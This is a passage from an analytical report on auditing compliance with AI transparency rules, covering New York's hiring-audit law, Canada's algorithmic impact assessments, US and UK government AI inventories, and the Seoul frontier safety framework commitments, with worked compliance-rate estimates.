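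The comparison does measure differences in inspection, because both sets of inspectors reviewed the same companies. One set found 17 problems and the other found one. A full investigation might not confirm all 17, but the gap is so wide that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

### The city's reply, and 2026

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The point about resources is fair. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new money for the task when the law passed. She described its approach as "education-first". The claim about non-compliance is much weaker, because a department that receives few complaints and misses most of the problems in the audits it reviews would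 see little evidence of it even if it were widespread.

The department accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors found. These refusals matter more than the number accepted, because they leave employers that publish nothing out of the department's monitoring.

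The department's tone has changed since Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner at the start of 2026. In May he told the Council that the department was now authorised to employ 561 people, its most ever, and described a long series of cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and others (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). None of the cases he listed was under Local Law 144. In August the Washington Legal Foundation still said only that compliance "can tighten quickly" if the department carried out the audit's recommendations.

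More signs of interest had appeared by autumn. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools before the department contacted them. Law firms have a commercial reason to predict tougher enforcement, so their warnings are not evidence that enforcement has become tougher.

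If it does arrive, the official figures will need careful reading. The number of violations an agency records depends on three things:

violations recorded = violations that exist × share examined × share of those recognised

Suppose employers commit 200 violations in a year, and the department examines a tenth of them and recognises half of those, so it records 10. The next year, employers commit 150, but the department examines half and recognises 80 per cent of those, so it records 60. The official count has risen sixfold while the true number has fallen by a quarter. To interpret such a count, a reader would need to know how many employers the department examined, how it chose them and what its inspectors checked.

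## Checking that an assessment was done and is any good: Canada's algorithmic impact assessments

Canada's algorithmic impact assessments are much easier to find than the documents required by New York's hiring law, which researchers had to look for on hundreds of employers' websites, even though many of those employers may not have had to publish them. Canadian federal departments must complete an assessment, a structured questionnaire about risk, before they use software to help decide people's cases, and they must post the results on one public website, the Open Government Portal. Since November 2025 the government has also published a list of its AI systems. Outsiders can therefore count the assessments, compare them with the systems in use, and read them to judge their quality.

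### Whom the directive binds

The rule is Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for federal departments, brought it into force on 1 April 2019, and it covers systems that departments built or bought after 1 April 2020. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it binds about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt under its own statute, and so are the armed forces. The directive also exempts the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and others who answer directly to Parliament. National security systems are exempt too, although the Secretariat asks departments to comply as far as secrecy allows.

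The directive covers systems that help make an "administrative decision", meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a visa. These systems need not use AI or make the final decision. They include programs that summarise an applicant's file for an officer, but not programs that only apply a fixed legal criterion, such as a minimum age. Experiments that affect no real clients are exempt, and so are systems from before April 2020 unless a department has changed them significantly. The directive at first covered only services to the public. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it has also covered internal services, including hiring, since April 2023.

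Officially, the consequences of a breach range from extra training to financial penalties for individual officials. But in the 2022 report *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, from the Secretariat's own policy staff, acknowledged that the Secretariat had never disciplined anyone under the directive.

### From answers to an impact level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. According to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official instructions, questions about data and about effects on people carry nearly two-thirds of the risk points. A department that scores at least 80 per cent on the second group gets a discount on the first:

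final score = risk score × 0.85, if the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of the maximum

final score = risk score, otherwise

The final score, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level, and the level determines what else the department must do. The requirements below come from the April 2023 text of the directive, which the Treasury Board amended in 2025.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
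|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Explanation | General, published | To each client refused | To each client refused | To each client refused |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

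Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, when they must publish the final version. Anyone can then check the arithmetic. For example, Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that handles federal purchasing and pay, published an assessment with a risk score of 54, a mitigation score of 37 and a final score of 46, at Level II. The final score is the risk score after the 15% discount (54 × 0.85 = 45.9). Under the current questionnaire, a mitigation score of 37 out of 77 would earn no discount, so the department must have used an earlier version with a lower maximum. This means raw scores from different years are not comparable.

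### How many assessments departments have published

The number of assessments on the portal grew slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* repeats an early Globe and Mail count of one assessment, by the Treasury Board itself. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported two in 2021, and Bitar and colleagues reported five in 2022. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reported 18 early in 2024, and World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported 22 by August of that year.

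At least two more assessments followed. In November 2024, the Canada Border Services Agency (2024) posted one on a smartphone app for travellers reporting remotely, and in August 2025 the immigration department posted one on facial recognition for passports. That brings the total to at least 24, and possibly many more by now.

Bitar and colleagues suggested that the early count was low because the directive did not apply to older systems, the pandemic had drawn staff away, and some departments may not have known about the rule. These reasons are all plausible, though the last would mean that the Secretariat had not reached some of the departments it was regulating. Bitar and colleagues also argued that departments had been slow to automate decisions, citing the small number of published assessments as evidence. That reasoning is circular, because the number would be just as small if departments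 were automating decisions and skipping the assessment. The same report cites a government briefing that found more than 300 AI projects under way in 2019–20, at varying stages of development.

### Two lists that look like denominators

Joanna Redden of Western University compiled the Tracking Automated Governance register from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported in 2024 that the register contained 303 tools, 95 per cent of them federal. Critics soon compared that figure with the 18 assessments then on the portal, a ratio of 6 per cent.

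The government then launched its own register in November 2025, covering over 400 systems in 42 institutions, from early research to tools in daily use (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries. Dividing 24 assessments by 409 also gives 6 per cent, but the match is a coincidence and neither figure is a compliance rate.

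Most of the difficulty arises because the lists count AI systems, while the directive covers decisions. A few entries in the government's register show how much this matters.

| Entry in the register | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| Tool that highlights key details for officers reviewing requests to hire foreign workers | Yes, if it is in use and dates from after April 2020 |
| Border agency software that matches names across databases | It assists a decision, but it may be too old or count as a national security system |
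| Canada Revenue Agency's detector of fraudulent transactions | No, because the agency is exempt |
| Assistant that answers civil servants' questions about travel expenses | No, because it decides nothing about anyone |

Of the 409 systems, 39 per cent were in production and 44 per cent were still in development. A system in development may not need a published assessment yet. Das and colleagues also found that 86 per cent were for internal use, but these should still be counted because they can affect people outside government. Officials operate the tool for reviewing foreign-worker requests, for example, but its output affects employers and migrants.

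Other errors run in the opposite direction. The directive covers simple rule-based software that officials have no reason to list in an AI register. Das and colleagues note that the government has more than 200 departments and agencies, most of which do not appear in the register. The OECD records that officials assembled the register from existing sources, including the published assessments, so if a department skipped an assessment, its system had one fewer way of being listed.

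### A defensible range

A better estimate would divide the 24 assessments by the number of systems in production that the directive covers. About 160 of the 409 systems are in production, but, as with New York's employers, nobody has published how many are covered. Of all the entries, 21 per cent use personal information, which a decision about an individual normally requires. If the same share applies to the systems in production, the directive would cover roughly 34 of them.

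| Share of running systems covered | Systems covered | Publication rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 160 | 15% |
| Half | 80 | 30% |
| 21 per cent | about 34 | about 70% |

These figures support only a rough range of 15 to 70 per cent, and its ends are not strict bounds. Decisions about businesses can fall under the directive without involving personal information, which would lower the top figure, and assessments posted since August 2025 would raise the figure in every row. Some of the 24 also concern systems that may no longer be running. For instance, the Public Health Agency of Canada (2021) assessed the ArriveCAN travel app's feature for recognising proof of vaccination during the pandemic. The range describes publication only, since a department may have completed an assessment and never posted it.

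To narrow the range, someone would have to decide whether the directive covers each running system and look for its assessment. Teresa Scassa, a law professor, observes that the assessments are supposed to be on the portal "(and some are)". In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, she suggests that each register entry should link to its assessment where there is one.

### Whether departments can score themselves too low

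A published assessment may still be a poor one. Departments answer the questions about their own systems, and a lower impact level means less work. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications researcher at Concordia University, suggested in Research Money's article that a questionnaire may be a weak evaluation tool and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation.

The discount for mitigation matters most near the boundary between levels. A system with a risk score of 98 out of 169, or 58 per cent, is at Level III. If the department reports enough safeguards, the score drops to 83.3, or 49 per cent, and the system moves to Level II. At that level, it can refuse applications without a human making the final decision, and it no longer needs the approval of the head of the department. The discount can move any system with a risk score between 51 and about 58 per cent from Level III to Level II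 in the same way. The department reports the safeguards itself, though they may be real and may justify the lower level.

Ignorance can lower the score as well. The Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, this treats an unexamined danger as a small one, so a team that has studied its system and found problems can score worse than one that has not looked. (On a mitigation question the instruction works against the department, since it makes the discount harder to earn.)

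Expert review is the main check on these assessments. In its guide for reviewers, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) asks them to examine the assessment and its supporting documents for the integrity of their content and for technical and ethical soundness. But Level I systems need no review, so a department that wrongly scores a system at Level I also avoids the review most likely to expose the error. None of this shows that departments understate their risks. To find out, independent assessors would have to rescore a sample of systems using the departments' internal documents.

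### Late assessments, missing reviews and updates

Bitar and colleagues found that departments had released some assessments only after the system was in use. This was poor transparency but not a breach, because the directive did not then say when to publish. It also did not require departments to publish the expert reviews, so the absence of a review beside an early assessment doesn't show that no expert looked at the system. Since April 2023 departments have had to publish both the assessment and the review before launch, so a late or missing document for a newer system counts as non-compliance. The 2025 portal entry for passport facial recognition lists "Peer Review" among its keywords.

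Updates are harder to judge. Departments must revise an assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The portal lists the date each record was last modified, but those dates can mislead. The blank questionnaire, which Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2020) posted in January 2020, is listed as last modified on 21 November 2024, as are the assessments for ArriveCAN and a disability benefit. The records for a mental health benefit and for privately sponsored refugees changed within a day of that date. An administrative clean-up of the website is a far likelier explanation than four departments reconsidering their risks in the same three days. Changes on scattered dates are better evidence of a review. For example, Public Services and Procurement Canada (2024) modified its assessment of an AI assistant for clearing pay backlogs in March 2025, eleven months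 after posting it. Even then, a reader would have to compare the two versions to learn whether any answer had changed.

An assessment is also only a forecast. The directive separately requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient each system is in practice. In late 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* still listed guidance on this requirement as "upcoming".

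### How the Treasury Board has changed the rules

The Treasury Board has at least acted on its staff's criticisms. Besides setting the new publication deadlines, the 2023 amendments required departments to test the underlying model for bias, not just the data. They also changed the directive's review schedule from every six months to every two years. Bitar and colleagues reported that, under the old timetable, the first set of amendments took more than 18 months to finalise and constant reviewing left the team less time to help departments comply.

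Further changes to the Directive took effect on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says they aim for greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024), the consultation draft, added a requirement to approve each assessment and named the Open Government Portal as the place to publish it. According to *SCITUS* (2026), existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

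The questionnaire has also grown, from 85 questions (51 on risk and 34 on mitigation) in an earlier edition of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* to 106 now. More detailed questions leave less room for vague answers, but a longer form also gives a busy department more reason to put it off. The Secretariat seems aware of this. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, reports that the Secretariat has been making the tool easier to use and more flexible for low-impact systems to encourage compliance. Whether a system gets that flexibility will depend on the impact level its own department gives it.

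## Checking a government's list of its AI systems: the United States and the United Kingdom

Canada's register of AI systems was a poor denominator partly because most departments did not appear on it. Every AI inventory has this weakness, because readers can see only the systems that officials chose to list. The United States ordered its federal agencies to publish inventories in 2020, and the United Kingdom began publishing records of individual algorithmic tools soon afterwards. In both countries, the centre of government orders its own departments to publish and does not fine those that ignore the order.

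### Tracing 45 duties

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) checked how far the US government had carried out three binding texts by November 2022. President Trump's executive order of February 2019 required agencies to promote AI research and plan how they would regulate AI. His order of December 2020 set principles for the government's own use of AI and required inventories of its AI systems. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required central offices to issue guidance and create a job category for AI specialists.

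The researchers searched each text for individual instructions, such as "shall publish" or "shall consider", and looked for public evidence that someone had carried them out. They counted a duty with a deadline as implemented even if the required result came late. They counted a duty as not implemented if they found no sign of a result that should have been public. If the text didn't require publication, or the evidence was unclear, they recorded the status as unknown.

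Their totals need some care. The main text gives 11 duties as implemented, but the appendix lists 12, which fits the 27 per cent that the paper reports. The summary table also has its "Implemented" and "Not implemented" headings the wrong way round. These counts come from the appendix:

| Text | Duties | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
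| 2020 order | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The lower bound is therefore 12 ÷ 45, or 27 per cent, and the upper bound is 38 ÷ 45, or 84 per cent. The range is wide mainly because many duties, such as considering AI when planning research, produce no document.

Agencies had demonstrably carried out about the same share of duties with deadlines (seven of 26, or 27 per cent) as of duties without them (five of 19, or 26 per cent). Within the two executive orders, the share was somewhat higher for duties with deadlines, but the government missed all four deadlines in the Act. All seven confirmed failures were duties with deadlines, because without a date it is hard to show that an agency has failed and is not still working on the task. Agencies also carried out some duties very late. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White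 House's budget office, issued its memo on regulating AI about 16 months after it was due.

### Which agencies had to publish

That memo required agencies with regulatory powers to publish AI plans by May 2021. Lawrence and colleagues found plans from five of 41 agencies, or 12 per cent. The researchers had to estimate the total of 41 because the duty applied only to agencies that a White House committee had designated, and the committee never published its list. They asked a committee member which agencies were on the list and got no answer.

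According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, the White House science office did not communicate which agencies it had designated. Some of the 36 agencies that published no plan may have had no duty to publish one, or no way to know that they did. The plans that were published did not always contain much. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the health department listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions.

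The inventories, due in March 2022, had a different problem. The order covered most agencies but did not specify whether an agency with no AI had to publish an empty list, or whether a bureau could rely on its parent department's list. Lawrence and colleagues therefore calculated the rate for six groups of agencies.

| Agencies counted | Total | With an inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with sub-agencies separate | 220 | 52 | 24% |
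| All, grouped under parents | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Over 400 employees, separate | 125 | 47 | 38% |
| Over 400 employees, grouped | 37 | 16 | 43% |
| Known to have used AI, separate | 49 | 26 | 53% |
| Known to have used AI, grouped | 23 | 11 or 12 | about half |

(The last row is uncertain because the paper's table has 11 agencies without an inventory, while its text has 11 with one.)

The rows for agencies known to have used AI are the most informative. An earlier survey of 142 agencies had identified the ones already using or testing machine learning. If one of these agencies published no list, it probably wasn't for lack of anything to report, although its uses might have been exempt or might have ended. The housing department had posted a statement that it had no relevant uses, but the survey had found at least one. The researchers therefore counted the department as compliant in the broader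 groups and as non-compliant here.

### What the auditors could see

Lawrence and colleagues searched the web, while GAO could examine what agencies had sent to OMB. GAO's 2023 report covers 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them had submitted inventories, which listed 1,241 uses of AI in total. Of the other three, two reported having no AI and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt.

That is a far higher rate than the researchers found from outside. The two groups of agencies differ, and GAO reported a year later, but part of the gap is probably due to agencies that made a list without publishing it. The National Science Foundation, for example, had said publicly that it had no uses covered by the order, but its submission to OMB contained six.

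GAO classed 888 of the 1,241 uses as public. The other 353 included uses for which the agency had left the question about publication blank, so not all of them were secret. GAO counted no public uses at the Department of Energy, though Lawrence and colleagues had found a list of 45 on the department's website.

GAO also found that only five of the 20 agencies had given complete information for every use they reported, and those five had 19 uses between them. Of the other 15, many had left required fields blank, and nine had included research projects, which the order excluded. These projects made up 277 of the 1,241 entries. Four agencies had listed some uses twice, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

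The research projects, duplicates and non-AI entries make the total too high, while any systems that agencies left out would make it too low. GAO compared the inventories with the official template, which works well for finding blanks and duplicates but can't reveal systems that nobody entered. The Justice Department, one of the five agencies with complete information, had listed four uses at the time and was reporting more than 300 by 2025.

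### Looking for what is missing

To find omissions, a researcher needs a second list that does not depend on the first. Contracts, press reports, privacy assessments and replies to freedom-of-information requests can all supply names, as they did for the Canadian register that Joanna Redden compiled. The researcher then removes any tool that was not in use at the time or that the rules exempt, and looks for the rest in the inventory:

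estimated completeness = tools found in the inventory ÷ independently discovered tools that belong there

Suppose outsiders find 50 tools at one agency, ten of which are exempt. If 28 of the remaining 40 appear in the inventory, it is about 70 per cent complete. An inventory with 140 valid entries would then imply about 200 tools (140 ÷ 0.7). This assumes that the tools outsiders find are as likely as any others to be in the inventory. The estimate of completeness will be too high if officials readily list their best-known tools, and too low if they leave out the controversial ones that journalists pursue.

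Lawrence and colleagues did not calculate such a rate for individual tools, but they found some omissions. Customs and Border Protection had a public website and six privacy assessments for its Traveler Verification Service, a facial recognition system for border crossings, yet the system was missing from the inventory of the agency's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security. One office at the Department of Energy advertised more than 60 AI projects under way in 2020, but the department's inventory contained 45 uses, none of them from that office. The evidence about Energy is weaker because some of the 60 projects may have been research exempt from the inventory.

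Comparing lists by name alone can make a renamed tool look like one missing tool and one new one. In 2024 the US health department listed a tool called "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions", for reports about the safety of children released from its care. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found no entry with that name in 2025, but found a very similar one called "Structuring Notice of Concern Data".

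Exemptions are a bigger obstacle. The IRS, the US tax agency, had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, and 65 of them were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An outsider who knew of all 126 would therefore find more than half missing from the public list without the agency breaking any rule. GAO also found that the agency's own inventory left out some uses, which only someone with access to its records could establish. The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory, but its officials told GAO that it had 378 uses, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026).

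### Longer lists in 2024 and 2025

Congress made the inventories a legal requirement in a defence act for 2023, and more agencies have reported since. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 21 agencies reporting uses in 2023 and 41 in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 agencies that made submissions, perhaps because it includes some that had nothing to list. It reports 3,611 uses, up 105 per cent from 1,757 in 2024, though other counts put the rise at about 70 per cent.

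A list may grow because agencies use more AI, report it better or count it differently. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the 2025 inventory, told FedScoop that the growth was "probably both and also NASA". NASA's list had grown sharply in a year, to 425 uses. But it had already reported 390 to OMB for 2022, including research projects that it should have left out, so much of the recent growth may come from changes in what it counted.

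Some gaps remained in agencies' AI inventories. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024 and posted its first, listing seven uses, in March 2026. The Justice Department described its 2025 inventory as incomplete, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

### The deadline of April 2026

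Besides listing their systems, agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI under memo M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025. High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact. It must also monitor the system for harm, train the staff who operate it and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. After that, they were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that fell short, unless they had a waiver. Agencies must disclose waivers publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

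Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses (12 per cent) as high-impact. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the situation at 15 of them.

| Position in April 2026 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported full compliance and published safeguard details | Labor, Veterans Affairs |
| Published entries showing safeguards missing or unfinished | NASA, State, Environmental Protection Agency |
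| Relabelled its deployed high-impact uses as lower-impact | Energy |
| Did not label uses by risk | General Services Administration |
| Listed no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
| Published no update and did not reply | Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation |

Only two of the 15 agencies had clearly met the deadline by their own account. Compliance would look better if counted by system rather than by agency, because Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, while Labor had only one such use. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory still listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete.

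Waivers were rare, and FedScoop reported no extensions. The Department of Energy waived an independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it had labelled the tool not high-impact, so it may not have needed the waiver.

A government-wide rate is harder to calculate. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of the White House data, found most safeguard fields blank and an appeal process in only 16 of the 445 high-impact entries. That 4 per cent is not a compliance rate, because the safeguards must be in place only once a system is deployed, and many of the 445 were still in development or on trial. An appeal process is also not appropriate for every system, and a blank field does not prove that a safeguard is missing.

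### Changing the label

An agency can reach full compliance without adding any safeguards. Suppose it has ten deployed high-impact systems and six meet the requirements, so its compliance rate is 60 per cent. It then retires one of the other four, moves one back to a pilot and reclassifies two as not high-impact. Only the six compliant systems still count, so the rate is now 100 per cent.

Some of these changes are more suspicious than others. The memo requires agencies to retire unsafe systems, and Veterans Affairs retired or withdrew four from use. A limited pilot is exempt from most of the requirements. Relabelling is legitimate if the first label was wrong, but the agency decides that itself, much as Canadian departments score their own impact assessments.

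The health department's list shows how much depends on this judgement. The department listed 447 uses in 2025 and labelled two of them, less than 1 per cent, as high-impact. Veterans Affairs gave that label to 59 per cent of its uses and Justice to 36 per cent. None of the four uses that the health department had placed in the equivalent categories in 2024 was labelled high-impact a year later. One of the four was a Palantir system that helps officials review information about children separated from their parents. The department said the system only extracts facts from notices, so its output is not a principal basis for any decision.

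That could be correct, because a tool that copies a name into a searchable field does not decide a case, although an error could still affect the child. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that such explanations were only two sentences long, which is too little for an outsider to judge whether the department had interpreted the definition faithfully. The department listed both of its remaining high-impact uses as still in development, so by its own labels it had to do almost nothing to meet the deadline.

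### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the update with the January version and found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard sections for its more than 50 high-impact uses. But the changes varied widely from entry to entry.

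- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason and deleted safeguard information that it had already published.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status and removed its safeguard fields, although the tool had been operational since September 2025.
- ICE retired "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond, and a tool for screening job applicants' CVs.
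- The Transportation Security Administration raised one tool to high-impact and added information on its safeguards, but wrote that an appeal process did not apply.

An official check that an inventory contains the required information can pass an entry that is wrong. In January the department listed ICE's translation tool as not yet deployed. GAO reviewed that inventory in February and found that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In July the department changed the entry to show that the tool had been in use since June 2025. Comparing successive versions of the list revealed the error, and anyone who saves old copies can do the same.

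### Britain's algorithm records

The UK government publishes a separate record for each tool under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. According to the government's account, carried by the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI), officials issued the first version of the standard in November 2021, tested it with public bodies in the first half of 2022, and then published six records from central government, police forces and regulators. Each record has a plain summary for the public and technical details for specialists, as Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains.

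At first, no public body had to take part in the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, dates the mandate for central departments and their arm's-length bodies to 2025. But Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* (2025) says the policy on which bodies and tools the mandate covers was last updated in December 2024.

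The government then set a target of publishing records, by the end of 2025, for every tool within the standard's scope that departments had identified as of March that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government met this target and that the total had reached 125 records by spring 2026, when the paper was written.

This is a real improvement on six, but the target covered only tools that departments had "identified". A department that had 20 tools within scope, identified 12 and published 12 records would have met the target, even though eight of its tools had no record. The target also excluded arm's-length bodies and anything that departments adopted after March 2025. Some of the 125 records do not count towards the target because they come from bodies such as police forces. Testing the claim would require comparing the records with contracts, press reports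 and information requests, as in the United States.

The British total of 125 and the American total of 3,611 are not comparable, so the gap does not show that British departments are hiding more. The US inventories include routine office software, with 102 entries for versions of Microsoft's Copilot alone. The British records concentrate on tools that directly affect citizens, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*.

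### What moved the numbers

British departments published more about their algorithms after the government added a legal or administrative duty and a target with a deadline to a voluntary scheme. The duty and the target came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered more. Departments were probably also using more algorithms, which may explain some of the increase.

In the United States, publicity seems to have helped. Lawrence and colleagues released their findings as a working paper in December 2022, and at least eight agencies then published an inventory or an explanation. But Congress was writing the inventories into statute at about the same time, so the change cannot be attributed to the paper alone. The researchers also note that all but one of the agencies they knew to have published afterwards come under an act that gives OMB more authority over their finances, which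 suggests that pressure from the White House played a part.

Putting one named official in charge of all of an office's AI uses may also improve reporting. At the Department of Energy, each of the three offices that reported any AI uses had done this. Lawrence and colleagues suspected that the offices that reported none had nobody in that role. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one department. Compliance was better in another case. In 2024 GAO found that the government had carried out 13 management and staffing requirements from President Biden's executive order on AI. Central offices such as OMB were responsible for many of them, and setting up a council is easier than finding every AI system in a large department.

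Agencies also got better at publishing their AI compliance plans, which clearer instructions from central government may explain. They had to publish plans for complying with M-25-21 by 30 September 2025, and FedScoop soon found about 20 plans. Lawrence and colleagues had found only five of the earlier AI plans eighteen months after their deadline.

When agencies fall short, they usually blame missing staff or unclear rules, and there is good evidence for both. GAO found that job cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support its AI tools. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that they had entered "FDA approved" as a project's stage of development because none of the template's options fitted and there was no "other" option. Lawrence and colleagues add that agencies may have put little effort into the 2020 order because Trump issued it after losing the election.

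Homeland Security had another possible excuse in April 2026, because a partial government shutdown had disrupted it for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse missing a deadline the department had known about for a year. Anex-Ries thought agencies had been given even longer, because the Biden administration had issued similar requirements in March 2024. A staff shortage can explain why a department left a safeguard field blank, but is a poor explanation for deleting an entry that staff had already made.

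## Checking a promise with a deadline: the Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined later. This pledge is unusually easy to check because the public knows who signed it, what they had to publish and by when. A company that did not publish a framework broke the pledge, whatever it was doing in private.

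### What the companies promised

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the full text. The framework had to focus on severe risks, and four of the text's eight numbered paragraphs set out most of what it should cover. A company would:

- assess the risks of its most capable models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
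- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them and give examples;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds;
- state what it would do if a model reached one and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard could bring the risk back down.

A footnote adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The text also repeats all eight White House commitments in a single sentence.

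Companies kept some room for manoeuvre. Their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly, and they may withhold details that would increase risk or give away too much commercial information. The text doesn't let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. It also appoints nobody to check compliance. The forum post, written when the companies signed, warned that "if a company makes a basically meaningless RSP, people might not notice". (RSP stands for responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's name for its framework.)

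### What a framework contains

In a frontier safety framework, a company names dangerous abilities, tests each new model for them, and commits to particular safeguards if a model has any of them.

Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), list three aims for those safeguards: the model should resist jailbreaks, OpenAI should detect harmful use, and only vetted users should get the riskier kinds of access. A second threshold, "Critical", covers abilities such as helping an expert develop a highly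 dangerous new threat. At that level OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

The novice, the weapon and the ban on release are fairly definite, but "meaningful" and "sufficiently" are vague, and OpenAI's own leadership makes the final decision on what counts as either.

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

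| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | – |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | – |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | – |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
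| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Ways to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Every company included the elements that cost it least. The gaps are mostly in the parts that could delay a product.

### Who published, and when

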